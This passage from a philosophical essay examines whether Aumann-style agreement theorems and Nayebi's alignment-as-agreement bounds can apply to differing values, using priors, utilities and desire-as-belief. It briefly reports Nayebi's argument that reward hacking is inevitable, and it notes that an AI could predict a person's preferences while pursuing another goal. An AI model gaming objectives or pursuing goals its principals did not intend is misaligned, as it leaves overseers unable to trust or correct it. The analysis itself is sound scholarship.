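Nayebi concludes from the lower bounds that encoding "all human values" is intractable. The lower bound that applies to all methods gives this conclusion only limited support. With 10 agents, 100 objectives and an ε of 0.01, it is about 66,000 bits if the unspecified constant is 1. That is about eight kilobytes, less than many photographs take up. The bound becomes enormous only if the number of agents or objectives does, as in the example Nayebi gave in a June 2026 talk of a separate objective for every possible situation.

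Large task spaces are a more serious problem. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, then D is 2¹⁰⁰. With two agents, one objective, and ε and δ both equal to 0.1, the second term of the upper bound is about 1.3 million, but the first is about 5 × 10³⁰. The first term, which contains D, arises because the agents start with different priors. Aaronson's limit for people with a common prior does not depend on D.

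Sometimes no amount of conversation will remove that difference. Suppose two agents estimate the chance that a plan will succeed, one starting at 0.2 and the other at 0.8, and neither has any private information. Their messages can't reveal anything about the plan's chances, so neither has a reason to change its estimate. Nayebi's proof relies on the claim that if agents still disagree, one of them will soon learn something new about the situation from a message. That claim fails here, so the upper bound appears to need a further assumption, that agents who disagree always have something left to learn from each other.

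Real people and computers also can't carry out ideal Bayesian calculations. Nayebi considers agents who estimate averages by drawing random samples, and proves an upper limit on the time they need to agree that grows exponentially with D. Even for two agents with a common prior, one objective, and ε and δ both equal to one half, the limit is a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper limit for one method, so it doesn't show that agreement would take that long.

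Nayebi also proves a lower bound for methods that use this kind of sampling. Two agents whose priors differ by ν may need on the order of 1/ν samples before they start to talk. If their priors differ by about one part in a million, because they disagree about a very rare situation, they may need about a million samples. Nayebi argues that rare but very harmful situations will therefore get too little attention. In his view, this makes reward hacking inevitable, meaning that AI systems will sometimes score well on an objective while failing to do what people wanted.

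He recommends concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety. His definition of agreement gives another reason to do so. It allows failure with probability δ, so agents can satisfy it while disagreeing completely about a disaster whose probability is less than δ.

### Whose objective it is

In Nayebi's framework, each agent has its own prior, but all agents share the same objective function fⱼ, which depends on the task and the situation. Nayebi points out that the framework can also cover decisions if fⱼ records which action is best according to a utility function, but that utility function also belongs to the task. If all the agents knew exactly what situation they were in, they would therefore have nothing left to disagree about.

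Nayebi argues for treating alignment as agreement on the grounds that earlier theoretical approaches, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, already depend on repeated reasoning, mutual updating, common knowledge and convergence within a shared framework. This argument does not specify whose preferences fⱼ should represent. An early version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), asks when capable AI agents can efficiently align their actions with human preferences, so one natural reading is that fⱼ represents what the human already prefers. On this reading, the human does not need to acquire new values, and the AI system has to work out what the human's values imply in situations that neither fully understands.

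This reasonably describes an AI system advising one person. Suppose Lena is the horse's only owner, and she and an AI adviser both estimate how good an operation would be by her standards. They may have seen different evidence about the horse, and the adviser may also be unsure how much she minds its lameness. Either way, they are estimating the same quantity, so exchanging estimates can help.

But an accurate estimate of what Lena wants does not make the adviser want it too. Marc knows her utilities exactly and agrees that, by her standards, operating is worth 8 and not operating is worth 6, but he still refuses because he has other standards. An AI system could likewise predict her preferences perfectly while pursuing a different goal. Nayebi assumes in his talk that the agents are cooperative, so his theorems do not show how to make agents cooperative.

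If Lena and Marc are both owners, no single function represents what the humans already prefer. If their preferences are treated as two separate objectives, everyone could agree that operating is better by 2 on Lena's scale and worse by 1 on Marc's without agreeing on what to do. If the preferences are instead combined into a single objective, the operation goes ahead when both scales count equally, but not when Marc's counts three times as much. Someone has to choose these weights before the agents can estimate the combined score.

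The same problem can arise when people rate an AI system's answers. Two raters might score a blunt reply differently for helpfulness because one likes bluntness and the other doesn't. Nayebi's framework would treat their scores as two estimates of the same quantity, and further messages as a way to improve them. He recommends that people first reach consensus on a small list of objectives, but his theorems apply only after that.

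Nayebi also defends his model as a best case. He argues that if agreement is hard even for perfect reasoners who cooperate, it can only be harder for real people and AI systems. This is a good reason to take his lower bounds seriously when values differ, because agents with a shared objective are a special case of agents whose objectives may differ, and the worst case for the broader class must be at least as hard. The argument does not extend to his upper bound, since Lena and Marc could exchange messages forever without reaching the same decision about the horse.

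## Arguments for a common starting point: shared priors and shared tastes

Aumann's theorem assumes a common prior, and the theorem of Cave and Bacharach assumes like-mindedness, which comes close to assuming common values as well. Savage's theory supports neither assumption. Morris asks why economists accepted personal utilities but not personal priors. His question comes almost word for word from Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), which also contains an answer.

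### Unbiased probabilities and unbiased tastes

Aumann answers that utilities express tastes, which are personal by nature. It would be silly to ask for an unbiased taste, but people do try to make unbiased estimates of probability, and they criticise each other for wishful thinking. They also ask experts how likely a flood is, whereas Aumann thought nobody could sensibly ask an expert what to like.

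Aumann's contrast is plausible for ordinary tastes, such as a taste in ice cream. It is less plausible for someone who asks a wise friend whether a successful career is worth a lonely life. Part of the question concerns what the career would be like, but part seems to concern what matters. If some claims about what is good are true, some people may know more of them than others. Applying the contrast to moral values therefore assumes that there is nothing to be an expert on.

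Economists call the assumption of a common prior the Harsanyi doctrine, after the game theorist John Harsanyi. It allows people's probabilities to differ only because their information differs. Aumann could see no rational basis for disagreement between people who had always received the same information. He thought it just possible that Savage would have accepted this as an extra axiom, since Savage had said he would welcome any standard of reasonable judgement he had overlooked.

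Aumann also had a practical reason for the assumption. In the following game, Nora picks a row and Karl picks a column at the same time, and Karl pays Nora the amount shown. A negative number means she pays him.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Nora can guarantee herself at least 1 by playing top, and Karl can limit his loss to 1 by playing left. One would expect rational players to make these safe choices, but they may not if their priors differ. Suppose Nora plays only middle or bottom and Karl only centre or right. Whichever row she picks, Nora thinks there is a 2/3 chance that Karl will pick the column that pays her 9. Whichever column he picks, Karl thinks there is a 2/3 chance that Nora will pick the row that costs her 9. Each then expects to gain 9 × 2/3 − 9 × 1/3 = 3, although one player's gain is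 always the other's loss. Given their beliefs, neither would do better by switching to the safe choice, which would bring in only 2. Aumann objected that allowing different priors in this way hides the conflict of interest that game theory is meant to analyse.

Other economists have worried that different priors could explain any behaviour. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, replies that economists accept freely chosen utilities, which are no less arbitrary. The worry is also exaggerated, because Hellman (2007), in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, shows that when two people's estimates are common knowledge, the distance between their priors limits how far apart the estimates can be. Even if economists find it convenient to assume a common prior, that is no evidence that real people share one.

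### The search for a moment of equal information

If people's beliefs differ only because their information differs, it should be possible to imagine a time before they received any of it. Hellman mentions the obvious objection that there never was such a time, because people receive different sensory data from birth and interpret them differently.

In a 1985 draft of his paper, Aumann imagined people before they had received any information, even the information in their genes. Each would be an "empty shell" that could reason but did not know which person it would become. Nothing would distinguish one shell from another, so they would all have the same prior. Gilboa (1992), in *Why the Empty Shells Were Not Fired*, explains that Aumann dropped the argument after finding a flaw in it. Two shells could contain exactly the same sentences and still disagree, for example if both contained "I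 am more likely than the other shell to become player 1".

One could replace "I" with the shells' names, but then neither shell would know which name was its own. Gilboa argues that a rational shell in that position could never find out. If an angel whispered "You are David" into an ear, that would inform only a listener who already knew whose ear it was. Gilboa also points out that the argument needs an extra assumption even without this problem, since one could ask why the shells should be the same just as easily as Aumann asked why they should differ.

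Faruk Gul criticized the published version in 1998 in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (2023 reprint), which considers two ways to read a model with a common prior. On the first, the prior describes what people actually believed at an earlier time. Hédoin explains that nothing then requires them to have had the same beliefs or to have known each other's. On the second, the model only records people's current beliefs, including those about each other's beliefs. Gul argues that the prior then describes nobody's beliefs at any time, so assuming that people share it is meaningless.

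According to Hédoin, Aumann replied that the earlier stage can be hypothetical, as situations in axiomatic arguments often are. Aumann proved that a common prior exists if people with the same information always have the same probabilities and everyone updates by Bayes' rule. Hédoin objects that the first condition restates the Harsanyi doctrine, so the proof will persuade only those who already accept the doctrine.

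An example in Hellman and Pintér (2024), *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, helps with part of this dispute. Suppose one of five cards is drawn, and a player learns only whether it is one of the first three or one of the last two. The player will have the same posteriors whether their prior was 1/5 for each card, or 1/6 for each of the first three and 1/4 for each of the last two. If the player started with the second prior and someone else started with the first, the two will behave from then on exactly as if they had shared a prior. So the common prior assumption can be understood, as in the betting test for a common prior, as a claim about people's present beliefs alone. This makes the assumption meaningful, but gives no reason to think that rational people must satisfy it.

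Harsanyi hoped that principles such as simplicity would pick out a single rational prior. Hédoin argues that this fails when people have to predict each other. Suppose Ann uses such principles to predict what Ben will do. His choice depends on what he predicts she will do, so the principles will work for her only if he uses them too, and rationality alone does not guarantee that. Hédoin discusses Herbert Gintis's alternative, that common priors come from a common culture. If so, people from different cultures may have no common prior, even if none of them has made a mistake.

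### Hanson's argument from the origins of priors

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, considers only whether a person's prior is consistent with that person's own beliefs about where it came from, so his argument does not assume that people ever had the same information. As an extreme example, if you were convinced that fleas sing and then learned that an experimenter had altered your brain to give you odd beliefs, it would be irrational to stay convinced.

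His main example involves two astronomers who have seen the same data and disagree about whether the universe is infinite. They attribute the disagreement to different priors. Suppose one astronomer, Vera, has a prior of 0.8 for an infinite universe, and the other, Tomas, has a prior of 0.3.

In a standard Bayesian model everyone's prior is fixed and known to all, so Vera cannot ask how likely she was to get a different one. Hanson adds an imaginary earlier stage at which she is unsure both about the universe and about who will get which prior. He calls her probabilities at that stage her pre-prior, written q here, and requires that

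q(E given that Vera gets prior p₁ and Tomas gets prior p₂) = p₁(E)

If Vera updated her pre-prior on who got which prior, she should arrive at the prior she actually has. Let E be the claim that the universe is infinite. Given that Vera gets a prior of 0.8 for E and Tomas gets 0.3, her pre-prior must give E a probability of 0.8. Given that they get each other's priors instead, it must give E a probability of 0.3.

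If Vera believes that chance decided who got which prior, as if by a coin toss, then E should have the same probability under both suppositions, because the toss has no connection with the size of the universe. But the requirement makes that probability 0.8 under one and 0.3 under the other. Vera can avoid the contradiction only by believing that she was more likely to get the high prior if the universe is infinite. She must also believe that, once she knows her own prior, Tomas's gives her no further information about the universe. In a later post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson describes this as believing that "my prior had special origins".

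Few people could defend such a belief. If there were a gene for optimism, a brother and sister would have the same chance of inheriting it, and neither would be more likely to inherit it in a world where optimism was justified. Hanson thinks the same is true of attitudes children pick up from the adults around them. Some children may learn more from those adults than others do, but he counts that as a difference in information.

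The argument gives Vera a good reason to abandon 0.8, but it doesn't fully determine which probability she should adopt instead. Hanson allows pre-priors to differ. If Vera's gives E a probability of 0.7 and Tomas's gives it 0.4, and both think that chance assigned their priors, consistency requires her to move to 0.7 and him to 0.4, so they would still disagree. One could then ask where their pre-priors came from and repeat the argument, but they could end up disagreeing again. Hanson's argument therefore supports distrusting an accidental opinion more strongly than it supports the claim that everyone should have the same one.

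### Applying the argument to values

In the dam example, Ben counts the loss of the valley as 12 and Ann counts it as only 3. Suppose Ben discovers that a coin toss decided which of two families adopted him, and that he would have cared as little about the valley as Ann does if he had grown up in the other family. Whether he should now care less depends on whether there is a truth about value that his attitude could get right or wrong.

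If there is a fact about whether losing the valley is worse than suffering a flood, let E be the claim that it is worse. Suppose Ben gives E a probability of 0.9 and Ann gives it 0.2, each because of their upbringing. These are ordinary probabilities, so Hanson's argument applies as it did to the astronomers. Ben cannot keep his 0.9 if he thinks his upbringing had no better connection with the truth than Ann's. He might reply that growing up beside the valley taught him what it is worth. That would be information Ann lacks, and he could try to share it by taking her there. Even if the argument lowers his confidence in E, it changes his vote only if what he wants depends on what he thinks is good.

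The truth might instead be about what is good for a particular person. Some people inherit a sensitivity that makes coriander taste of soap. The gene that leads them to expect to dislike coriander also makes that expectation correct, so they don't need special luck to be right. Someone without the gene can be equally right to expect to enjoy it. Both can accept the usual account of genetic inheritance and keep their different opinions, because each opinion is about a different person's reaction to coriander.

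If there is no truth about value, Hanson's argument does not apply. His condition compares two probabilities of the same event, and Ben's 12 is not a probability. Ben may find the story of his adoption unsettling, and may even come to care less about the valley, but he would not be correcting an error. Similarly, people often learn that they met their spouse by pure chance and would otherwise have loved someone else, but this doesn't give them a reason to love their spouse less.

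### The case for common tastes

Harsanyi also made a claim about preferences that resembles his doctrine about beliefs. He held that the same general psychological laws govern everyone's preferences. If Ann and Ben want different things, the explanation lies in their biology, upbringing and experience, and anyone exposed to exactly the same causes would want the same things. One can write this as

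u(x) = V(x, c)

where u(x) is a person's utility for an outcome x, c stands for everything that shaped the person's preferences, and V is the same function for everyone. In the case of beliefs, a common prior and different information produce different posteriors. Here a common V and different causes produce different tastes.

Harsanyi's form of utilitarianism requires comparing how well off different people are. To do this, he imagined someone ranking possibilities such as "being Ann, with her tastes, after the dam is built" and "being Ben, with his tastes, after the dam is built". Philosophers call such rankings extended preferences. Harsanyi argued that rational people would agree on them if they had no private information about who they were, and Hédoin notes the parallel with the common prior. But people in that position closely resemble Aumann's empty shells. Gilboa observes that his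 objection therefore weakens both this kind of argument and John Rawls's argument from an original position in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be.

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. When people behave differently, economists should look for differences in prices, incomes and past consumption before they appeal to tastes. For example, people who have listened to a lot of music get more out of an hour of it, so they listen more, and their taste for music seems to have grown.

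Suppose an hour at a concert gives a beginner 1 unit of musical enjoyment and an experienced listener 5. Both value a unit of musical enjoyment at 1 and an hour spent on anything else at 3, so only the experienced listener goes to the concert. For each unit of enjoyment, the beginner would give up an hour worth 3, while the experienced listener gives up a fifth of an hour, worth 0.6. On Stigler and Becker's account, they have the same tastes but face different prices for musical enjoyment.

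This works well when an activity is a means to something that both people want. It also predicts that the beginner will go to more concerts after enough practice. It works less well for the dam dispute. One could suppose that Ann and Ben value "enjoyment of scenery" equally, and that years of walking in the valley have made Ben better at producing it. But Ben may want the valley to survive after he is dead, when he will not enjoy it. One could invent a further good, such as "satisfaction from the valley's survival", and suppose that Ben is better at producing that too, but then the claim that everyone has the same tastes would fit any behaviour. Stigler and Becker presented the claim as a research guide that one cannot directly prove, and it may be useful in that role even if people's final values differ.

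### Causes and objects of preference

The philosopher John Broome objected to the argument for universal extended preferences in his 1993 paper *A Cause of Preference is Not an Object of Preference*. The function V describes how causes produce preferences, so if Ann and Ben agree completely about V, they agree about psychology. It doesn't follow that they want the same things, even if each option includes a full description of the causes.

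Suppose Ben must rank two complete lives. In one, he has his own upbringing, loves the valley and keeps it. In the other, he has Ann's upbringing, doesn't mind losing the valley and is safe from floods. He may well prefer the first life while Ann prefers the second, even though both know that anyone with Ann's upbringing would be content in the second. Describing the causes as part of each option has not removed their effect, because Ben still ranks the options as someone with his own upbringing would. If we also add the causes of this new ranking to the options, he has to rank the longer descriptions, and he and Ann can disagree again.

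If Ann shows Ben the flood records that made her expect a flood, he gains the same reason to expect one. But if she tells him about the childhood that made her indifferent to valleys, he learns why she is indifferent without gaining a reason to be indifferent himself. So even if Harsanyi was right that the same causes would produce the same preferences, merely learning what caused each other's preferences need not bring people any closer in what they want.

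### Bets and trades

*Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman, 2003) describes an asset that is worth either 1 or 2 to whoever holds it. Suppose it is a share worth either $1,000 or $2,000. The owner thinks there is a 2/3 chance that it is worth $1,000, the buyer thinks there is a 1/3 chance, and neither has any private information. The owner therefore expects it to be worth about $1,333 and the buyer about $1,667. If they trade at $1,500, each expects to gain about $167.

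Now suppose the owner is selling a painting. Both people know everything about it, but the owner would sell it for anything above $1,333 and the buyer would pay up to $1,667. They again agree on $1,500. The table shows what each gains or loses, by their own standards.

| | Owner | Buyer | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share turns out to be worth $1,000 | +$500 | −$500 | $0 |
| Share turns out to be worth $2,000 | −$500 | +$500 | $0 |
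| Painting | +$167 | +$167 | +$333 |

The sale of the share is a bet that creates nothing, and either the buyer or the seller will regret it when the share's value becomes known. The sale of the painting moves it to the person who likes it more, and neither has to regret it, whatever they later learn about the world.

Suppose a broker buys from the owner for $1,400 and sells to the buyer for $1,600. With the share, both are pleased with the deal, but together they are certain to be $200 poorer, because they still have the same asset between them. With the painting, the broker also makes $200, but the owner and the buyer are each about $67 better off.

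The buyer's eagerness should also affect the two owners differently. The owner of the share should wonder whether the buyer knows something. If the share's owner and the buyer had a common prior, it could not be common knowledge that both expected to gain from the sale. The owner of the painting can be certain that the buyer likes it more than he does and still have no reason to like it more himself.

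People who bet against each other may have the same prior but different information, without realising how much the other knows. Lipman proves that this can be very hard to rule out. If two people have different priors, but neither rules out anything the other thinks possible, a model with a common prior can still reproduce their beliefs, their beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on up to any finite level. An interviewer who asked the owner and the buyer about these beliefs, level by level, could therefore never prove that their priors differed. Real markets are even harder to interpret, because people also sell shares when they need cash or want to take less risk, which are reasons like those of the painting's owner.

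A difference in taste is thus no sign that anyone has made a mistake, unlike a bet that both sides knowingly expect to win, which is at least a warning of one. This doesn't prove that values can't be mistaken. If there are truths about what is good, two people could both be wrong about them and still make a trade that each regards as a gain.

Differences in values can make a dispute easier to settle. Suppose Ann would give up the dam for any payment above $300, and Ben would pay up to $500 to save the valley. If he pays her $400, both prefer the result to building the dam, and neither has to change their mind about what the valley is worth.

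## Whether values can be treated as beliefs

If values were a kind of belief, the merging theorems might apply to them directly, and people who shared enough evidence would come to want the same things. One argument for treating values as beliefs is that we cannot always tell from people's choices how much comes from their probabilities and how much from their utilities, so an apparent difference in values might be a difference in beliefs. Another is that a rational person wants something to the extent that they believe it is good.

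### Two farmers and a poor harvest

Iris and Hugo are farmers who must each choose between two contracts whose payments depend on the next harvest. Iris thinks a good harvest and a poor one are equally likely, and a dollar is worth 1 unit of utility to her after either. Hugo gives a poor harvest a probability of only 0.2, but he has no savings, so a dollar is worth 1 unit to him after a good harvest and 4 after a poor one. Economists call a utility like Hugo's state-dependent, because it depends on the state of the world as well as on what he receives.

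| | Pays after a good harvest | Pays after a poor harvest | Worth to Iris | Worth to Hugo | Iris, after a drought warning | Hugo, after a drought warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady contract | $10 | $6 | 8 | 12.8 | 7 | 16 |
| Hardship contract | $4 | $11 | 7.5 | 12 | 9.25 | 21.1 |

Before the warning, any contract is worth 1.6 times as much to Hugo as to Iris, so they rank all contracts alike. They would pay the same amount for crop insurance, Iris because she thinks a poor harvest quite likely and Hugo because he would badly need the money after one.

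Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, shows that any prior and utility function have such doubles. Choose a positive number γ(s) for each state s, and let

new P(s) = γ(s) × P(s) / (average of γ)

new utility in state s = old utility / γ(s)

The two changes cancel in every expected utility, apart from a constant factor. Setting γ to 1.6 for a good harvest and 0.4 for a poor one converts Iris's probabilities and utilities into Hugo's.

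Iris and Hugo still make the same choices after updating by Bayes' rule. Suppose both hear a drought warning that is three times as likely before a poor harvest as before a good one. Iris's probability of a poor harvest rises to 0.75 and Hugo's to 0.43, and both switch to the hardship contract. An observer who watched them respond to the news still could not tell which of them expected a poor harvest.

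Savage's theory gives each person a unique probability function only because it assumes that a given prize is equally good in every state. Karni points out that this assumption does not follow from Savage's axioms and that no choice among Savage's acts could test it. An observer who assumed that a given sum of dollars is equally good for Hugo in every state would conclude that he gives a poor harvest a probability of 0.5.

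The trick could even give everyone a common prior, by moving all their differences into their utilities. Hanson considers this in *Rationality Requires Common Priors* and rejects it, since the same trick could just as easily give everyone different priors. He adds that calling an event unlikely is different from caring little about what happens if it occurs. *Realism and representations in decision theory* likewise holds that two descriptions can imply the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. On this view, there is a fact about what Hugo expects, even if his choice of contract does not reveal it.

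That fact can matter in practice. Karni imagines a boat owner who pays a skipper according to the boat's finishing place in a race. The owner does not realise that the skipper cares about winning as well as money, and wrongly assumes that the skipper shares his probabilities. At first the two errors cancel, and the contract works. Then a rival boat withdraws, and both men update their probabilities by Bayes' rule. The owner offers a new contract that he expects will make the skipper train hard, but the skipper may now prefer to train lightly.

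The errors stop cancelling because the news does not change the disutility of training. Suppose a chore lowers Iris's utility by 1 unit and Hugo's by 1.6, whatever the harvest. Before the drought warning, they would do it for the same number of contracts. After the warning, each contract is worth about 2.3 times as much to Hugo as to Iris, but the chore still lowers his utility by only 1.6, so he will do it for fewer contracts than she will. Karni proves that observations of this kind can identify a person's prior, but the method assumes that the disutility of the effort stays the same. Baccelli (2017) argues that identifying beliefs requires preferences that go beyond choices. For example, we could ask Hugo whether he would rather find $100 in a year with a good harvest or a poor one, although nobody can offer him a choice of harvests.

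If Iris and Hugo's beliefs merged, they would no longer choose the same contract. Suppose both study old records and arrive at a probability of 0.3 for a poor harvest. Iris now prefers the steady contract (8.8 against 6.1), and Hugo prefers the hardship contract (16 against 14.2).

Rescaling multiplies all of a person's utilities in a state by the same positive number, which never changes their order. A difference that consists only of rescaling therefore disappears once the state is known. When the harvest has failed, every dollar is worth 4 to Hugo and 1 to Iris, but the unit of utility is arbitrary and both prefer more money. Ann and Ben still disagree about the dam when a flood is certain, so rescaling cannot explain their dispute. To treat it as a dispute about beliefs, we would need states that settle whether losing the valley is worse than suffering a flood, as well as whether the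 flood will come.

### Desire as belief

Some philosophers think there are facts of that kind and that a rational person's desires follow their beliefs about them. David Hume denied that any belief rationally requires a particular desire. The philosopher David Lewis sided with Hume, and in 1988 he put the opposing view into the language of decision theory in order to refute it. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995) states the view, called the desire-as-belief thesis, as an equation:

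V(A) = P(A would be good)

V(A) is how strongly a person desires that A be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. If Ben is 60 per cent sure that the valley's survival would be good, he should desire it to degree 0.6.

*Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) sets out a simpler argument that Lewis gave in 1996. Lewis assumed that learning that A is true does not change how strongly one desires A. The equation then implies that learning that the valley will survive cannot change Ben's probability that its survival would be good, so the two claims must be independent for him. They must also stay independent whatever he learns, because the equation has to hold for a rational person at all times.

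But ordinary learning can destroy independence. Suppose Ben gives the valley a 0.5 chance of surviving and then learns only that at least one of the two claims is true.

| | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Valley survives, and its survival would be good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Valley survives, and its survival would not be good | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Valley is lost, and its survival would be good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
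| Valley is lost, and its survival would not be good | 0.2 | 0 |

His probability that survival would be good is now 0.75. If he then learned that the valley will survive, this probability would fall to 0.375/0.625, or 0.6. So he cannot satisfy the equation, Lewis's assumption and Bayes' rule all at once. Lewis concluded that the equation was false.

Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, instead reject Lewis's assumption that learning that A is true leaves A's desirability unchanged. Lewis was using Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the desirability of a claim is usually understood as how welcome the news of its truth would be. If you are almost certain to survive the day, the news that you will has little value. As a claim becomes certain, its desirability approaches that of no news at all, so learning that A is true generally changes how desirable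 A is.

Lewis made his assumption because he thought a possibility could be described so completely that the description would include how good it was. A change in one's opinions about goodness would then make no difference to the possibility's value. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that such a description would have to contain a claim about its own goodness. Someone can think it would be good if it rained tomorrow without accepting that such claims exist.

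They nonetheless reject the simple equation because of another example. Two of your friends fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good to save either one, and you want to save both about twice as much as you want to save one, so you would be indifferent between saving one for certain and a 50 per cent chance of saving both, if both would otherwise drown. Under the equation, your probability that saving both would be good would have to be almost 2, which is impossible. If you were 90 per cent sure that saving one would be good and 95 per cent sure that saving both would be, then under the equation you would want to save both only slightly more than you want to save one, yet someone who had just pulled one friend out of the water would go to great lengths to save the other.

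The trouble is that the equation confuses how sure a person is that something is good with how good they think it is. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed that a rational person desires something to the degree that they expect it to be good:

V(A) = Σ g × P(goodness is g, given A)

Someone who thinks the valley's survival is equally likely to have a value of 12 or 3 should desire it to degree 7.5. This formula can handle the case of the friends overboard, since it allows saving both to be better than saving one. Bradley and Stefánsson show that it follows from Jeffrey's theory, as long as the possibilities covered by claims of the form "the world is good to degree g" can change with a person's beliefs. They have to change because Jeffrey measures desirability from a zero point that depends on what the person already expects. The order of possible worlds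 from worst to best can still stay fixed and be the same for everyone.

Hájek and Pettit escape Lewis's argument by letting the meaning of "A would be good" depend on the believer's own state of mind. Lewis had foreseen this move and thought it too easy, because such a claim need not be about objective goodness. The move is also a problem for anyone hoping that values will converge. If Ann's belief that the dam would be good is partly about her own state of mind, and Ben's is partly about his, there may be no single hypothesis that evidence could settle for both of them. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* suggests avoiding Lewis's conclusion by adopting a version of causal decision theory, which judges acts by what they would bring about. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the friends overboard are still a counterexample to the simple equation in its causal form.

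So decision theory allows desires to follow beliefs about what is good, but it does not show that they do. Many defenders of Hume can accept the thesis as a claim about ideally rational people. Real people often fail to want what they believe to be good. Someone could be fully persuaded that the valley matters and still not care about it, so beliefs about value could converge without values converging.

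### Evidence about what is good

Suppose that people's desires follow their beliefs about what is good. Two people with different values then assign different probabilities to value hypotheses, which are claims about what is good. Mina assigns 0.9 to the hypothesis that only experiences make a life go well or badly, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that other things matter too, such as having real friends. Raj assigns them 0.1 and 0.9. Whether Mina and Raj come to agree depends on how likely each observation is under each hypothesis.

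Most observations, such as how often valleys flood, how many patients a hospital cures and which drugs relieve pain, are equally likely whether or not friendship matters in itself. Such evidence multiplies Mina's and Raj's odds by 1, so Mina stays at 0.9 and Raj at 0.1 however much of it they see. Meanwhile, their forecasts of floods and cures may merge completely.

Moral intuitions might be better evidence. Many people feel that a man whose wife and friends secretly despise him has a worse life than a man with exactly the same experiences whose wife and friends are sincere, even if the first man never finds out. If Mina and Raj agree that this intuition is twice as likely to occur if things other than experience matter than if only experience matters, it doubles the odds each of them gives to other things mattering. Ten independent intuitions of the same strength would multiply those odds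 by 1,024.

| | Probability that other things matter | Odds | Odds after ten intuitions | Probability after ten intuitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mina | 0.1 | 1:9 | 1,024:9 | 0.991 |
| Raj | 0.9 | 9:1 | 9,216:1 | 0.9999 |

Now they agree, and if Mina's desires follow her beliefs, she will start to care whether her friends are sincere.

The calculation depends heavily on both assumptions about the intuitions. If all ten came from a single upbringing, so that anyone who had one would have the rest, they would count as one piece of evidence, and Mina's probability would rise only to 0.18. She may also reject the likelihoods, perhaps because she thinks people evolved to hate deception because being deceived is usually dangerous, and so would have these intuitions whether or not deception harms someone who never discovers it. In that case her probability stays at 0.1 while Raj becomes almost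 certain. If she is merely unsure how reliable intuitions are, she and Raj may still disagree after seeing the evidence, for the same reason that Ines and Omar could not agree about the drug.

### Where agreed likelihoods could come from

Each hypothesis about a coin's bias implies a probability of heads, but the hypothesis that only experience matters implies nothing about what people will feel when they imagine a deceived husband. To get a likelihood from it, Mina and Raj also need a theory of how human minds respond to value, and they may disagree about that theory too.

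Mina and Raj could try to test people's intuitions as they would test a thermometer. Suppose they ask a friend twenty moral questions on which they already agree, and her intuitions match their answers on eighteen. If they conclude that she is right nine times out of ten, a single intuition from her in favour of Raj's view would raise Mina's credence in that view from 0.1 to 0.5. But the test covers only questions on which Mina and Raj agree, such as whether torture is bad. Mina can accept the result and still doubt that the friend is equally reliable on the questions that divide them.

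Moral philosophers answer the question about likelihoods in different ways. Many cognitivists, who think that moral judgements are beliefs, also hold that "good" refers to the same property whoever uses it. On their view, Mina and Raj disagree about a single hypothesis, and likelihoods for it at least make sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral disagreement lists factors that such philosophers use to explain why people have not yet agreed, including self-interest, prejudice, lack of imagination and too little systematic reflection. Recognizing any of these factors could help people agree on likelihoods. If a landowner who would profit from the dam feels that the valley is worthless, he would probably have felt this whether or not it was true, so both sides can discount his intuition.

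The entry describes a case in which such an explanation could discredit a whole moral outlook. Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett found that some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North, and attributed this to a culture of honour that permits harsh responses even to minor insults. They traced this culture to settlers from herding societies, where a reputation for revenge helped people keep their cattle. If they are right, Southerners might feel that an insult deserves a blow whether or not it does. But Northern intuitions have a history too, and one would need a reason to think that history is better connected to moral truth. Philosophers who appeal to systematic reflection face a similar difficulty, because they disagree about which method to use and what counts as applying it well.

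Non-cognitivists deny that moral convictions are beliefs. On one version of their view, to think that eating meat is wrong is to want people not to eat it, and two people disagree morally when their desires cannot both be satisfied. If this is right, a moral conviction is not a hypothesis, so Bayes' rule cannot assign it a probability. Evidence would settle only moral disagreements that depend on facts, such as how much animals suffer.

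Relativists can treat moral judgments as beliefs while giving up the common hypothesis. On the simplest form of relativism, Jane's statement that eating meat is wrong reports that she disapproves of it, and Eric's denial reports that he does not, so both statements can be true. If Jane and Eric share all their evidence, they will come to agree that she disapproves and he does not, and neither will have a reason to change their attitude. On a subtler form, they disagree about a single claim whose truth depends on the standards of the person assessing it. Aumann's theorem does not obviously cover such a claim, because in his model the state of the world determines whether each event happens, regardless of who is assessing it.

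### Values that someone rules out

People who agree perfectly about likelihoods can still fail to converge if one of them gives a rival value a probability of zero. If Mina is certain that only experience matters, no number of intuitions will change her mind. If she instead gives the rival view a probability of one in a million, twenty intuitions raise it to about 0.5 and twenty-seven raise it above 0.99. With enough evidence, the difference between zero and one in a million matters far more than the difference between one in a million and one in ten.

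Some people seem to be absolutely certain about values, though such certainty would be strange about floods. A believer may regard a commandment as beyond doubt, and some people would say that nothing could persuade them that cruelty is good. They may be exaggerating, and might doubt their view under pressure. But a person who means it gives zero probability to a rival view that someone else thinks possible. This violates the absolute continuity condition of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, so the theorem gives that other person no assurance that their opinions will merge.

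People also can't assign a definite probability to a value that nobody has thought of yet. Mina could set aside 5 per cent for "something else", but she couldn't say how likely any given intuition would be if that were true, so she wouldn't know how to update that 5 per cent.

### Claims about the good that refer to the speaker

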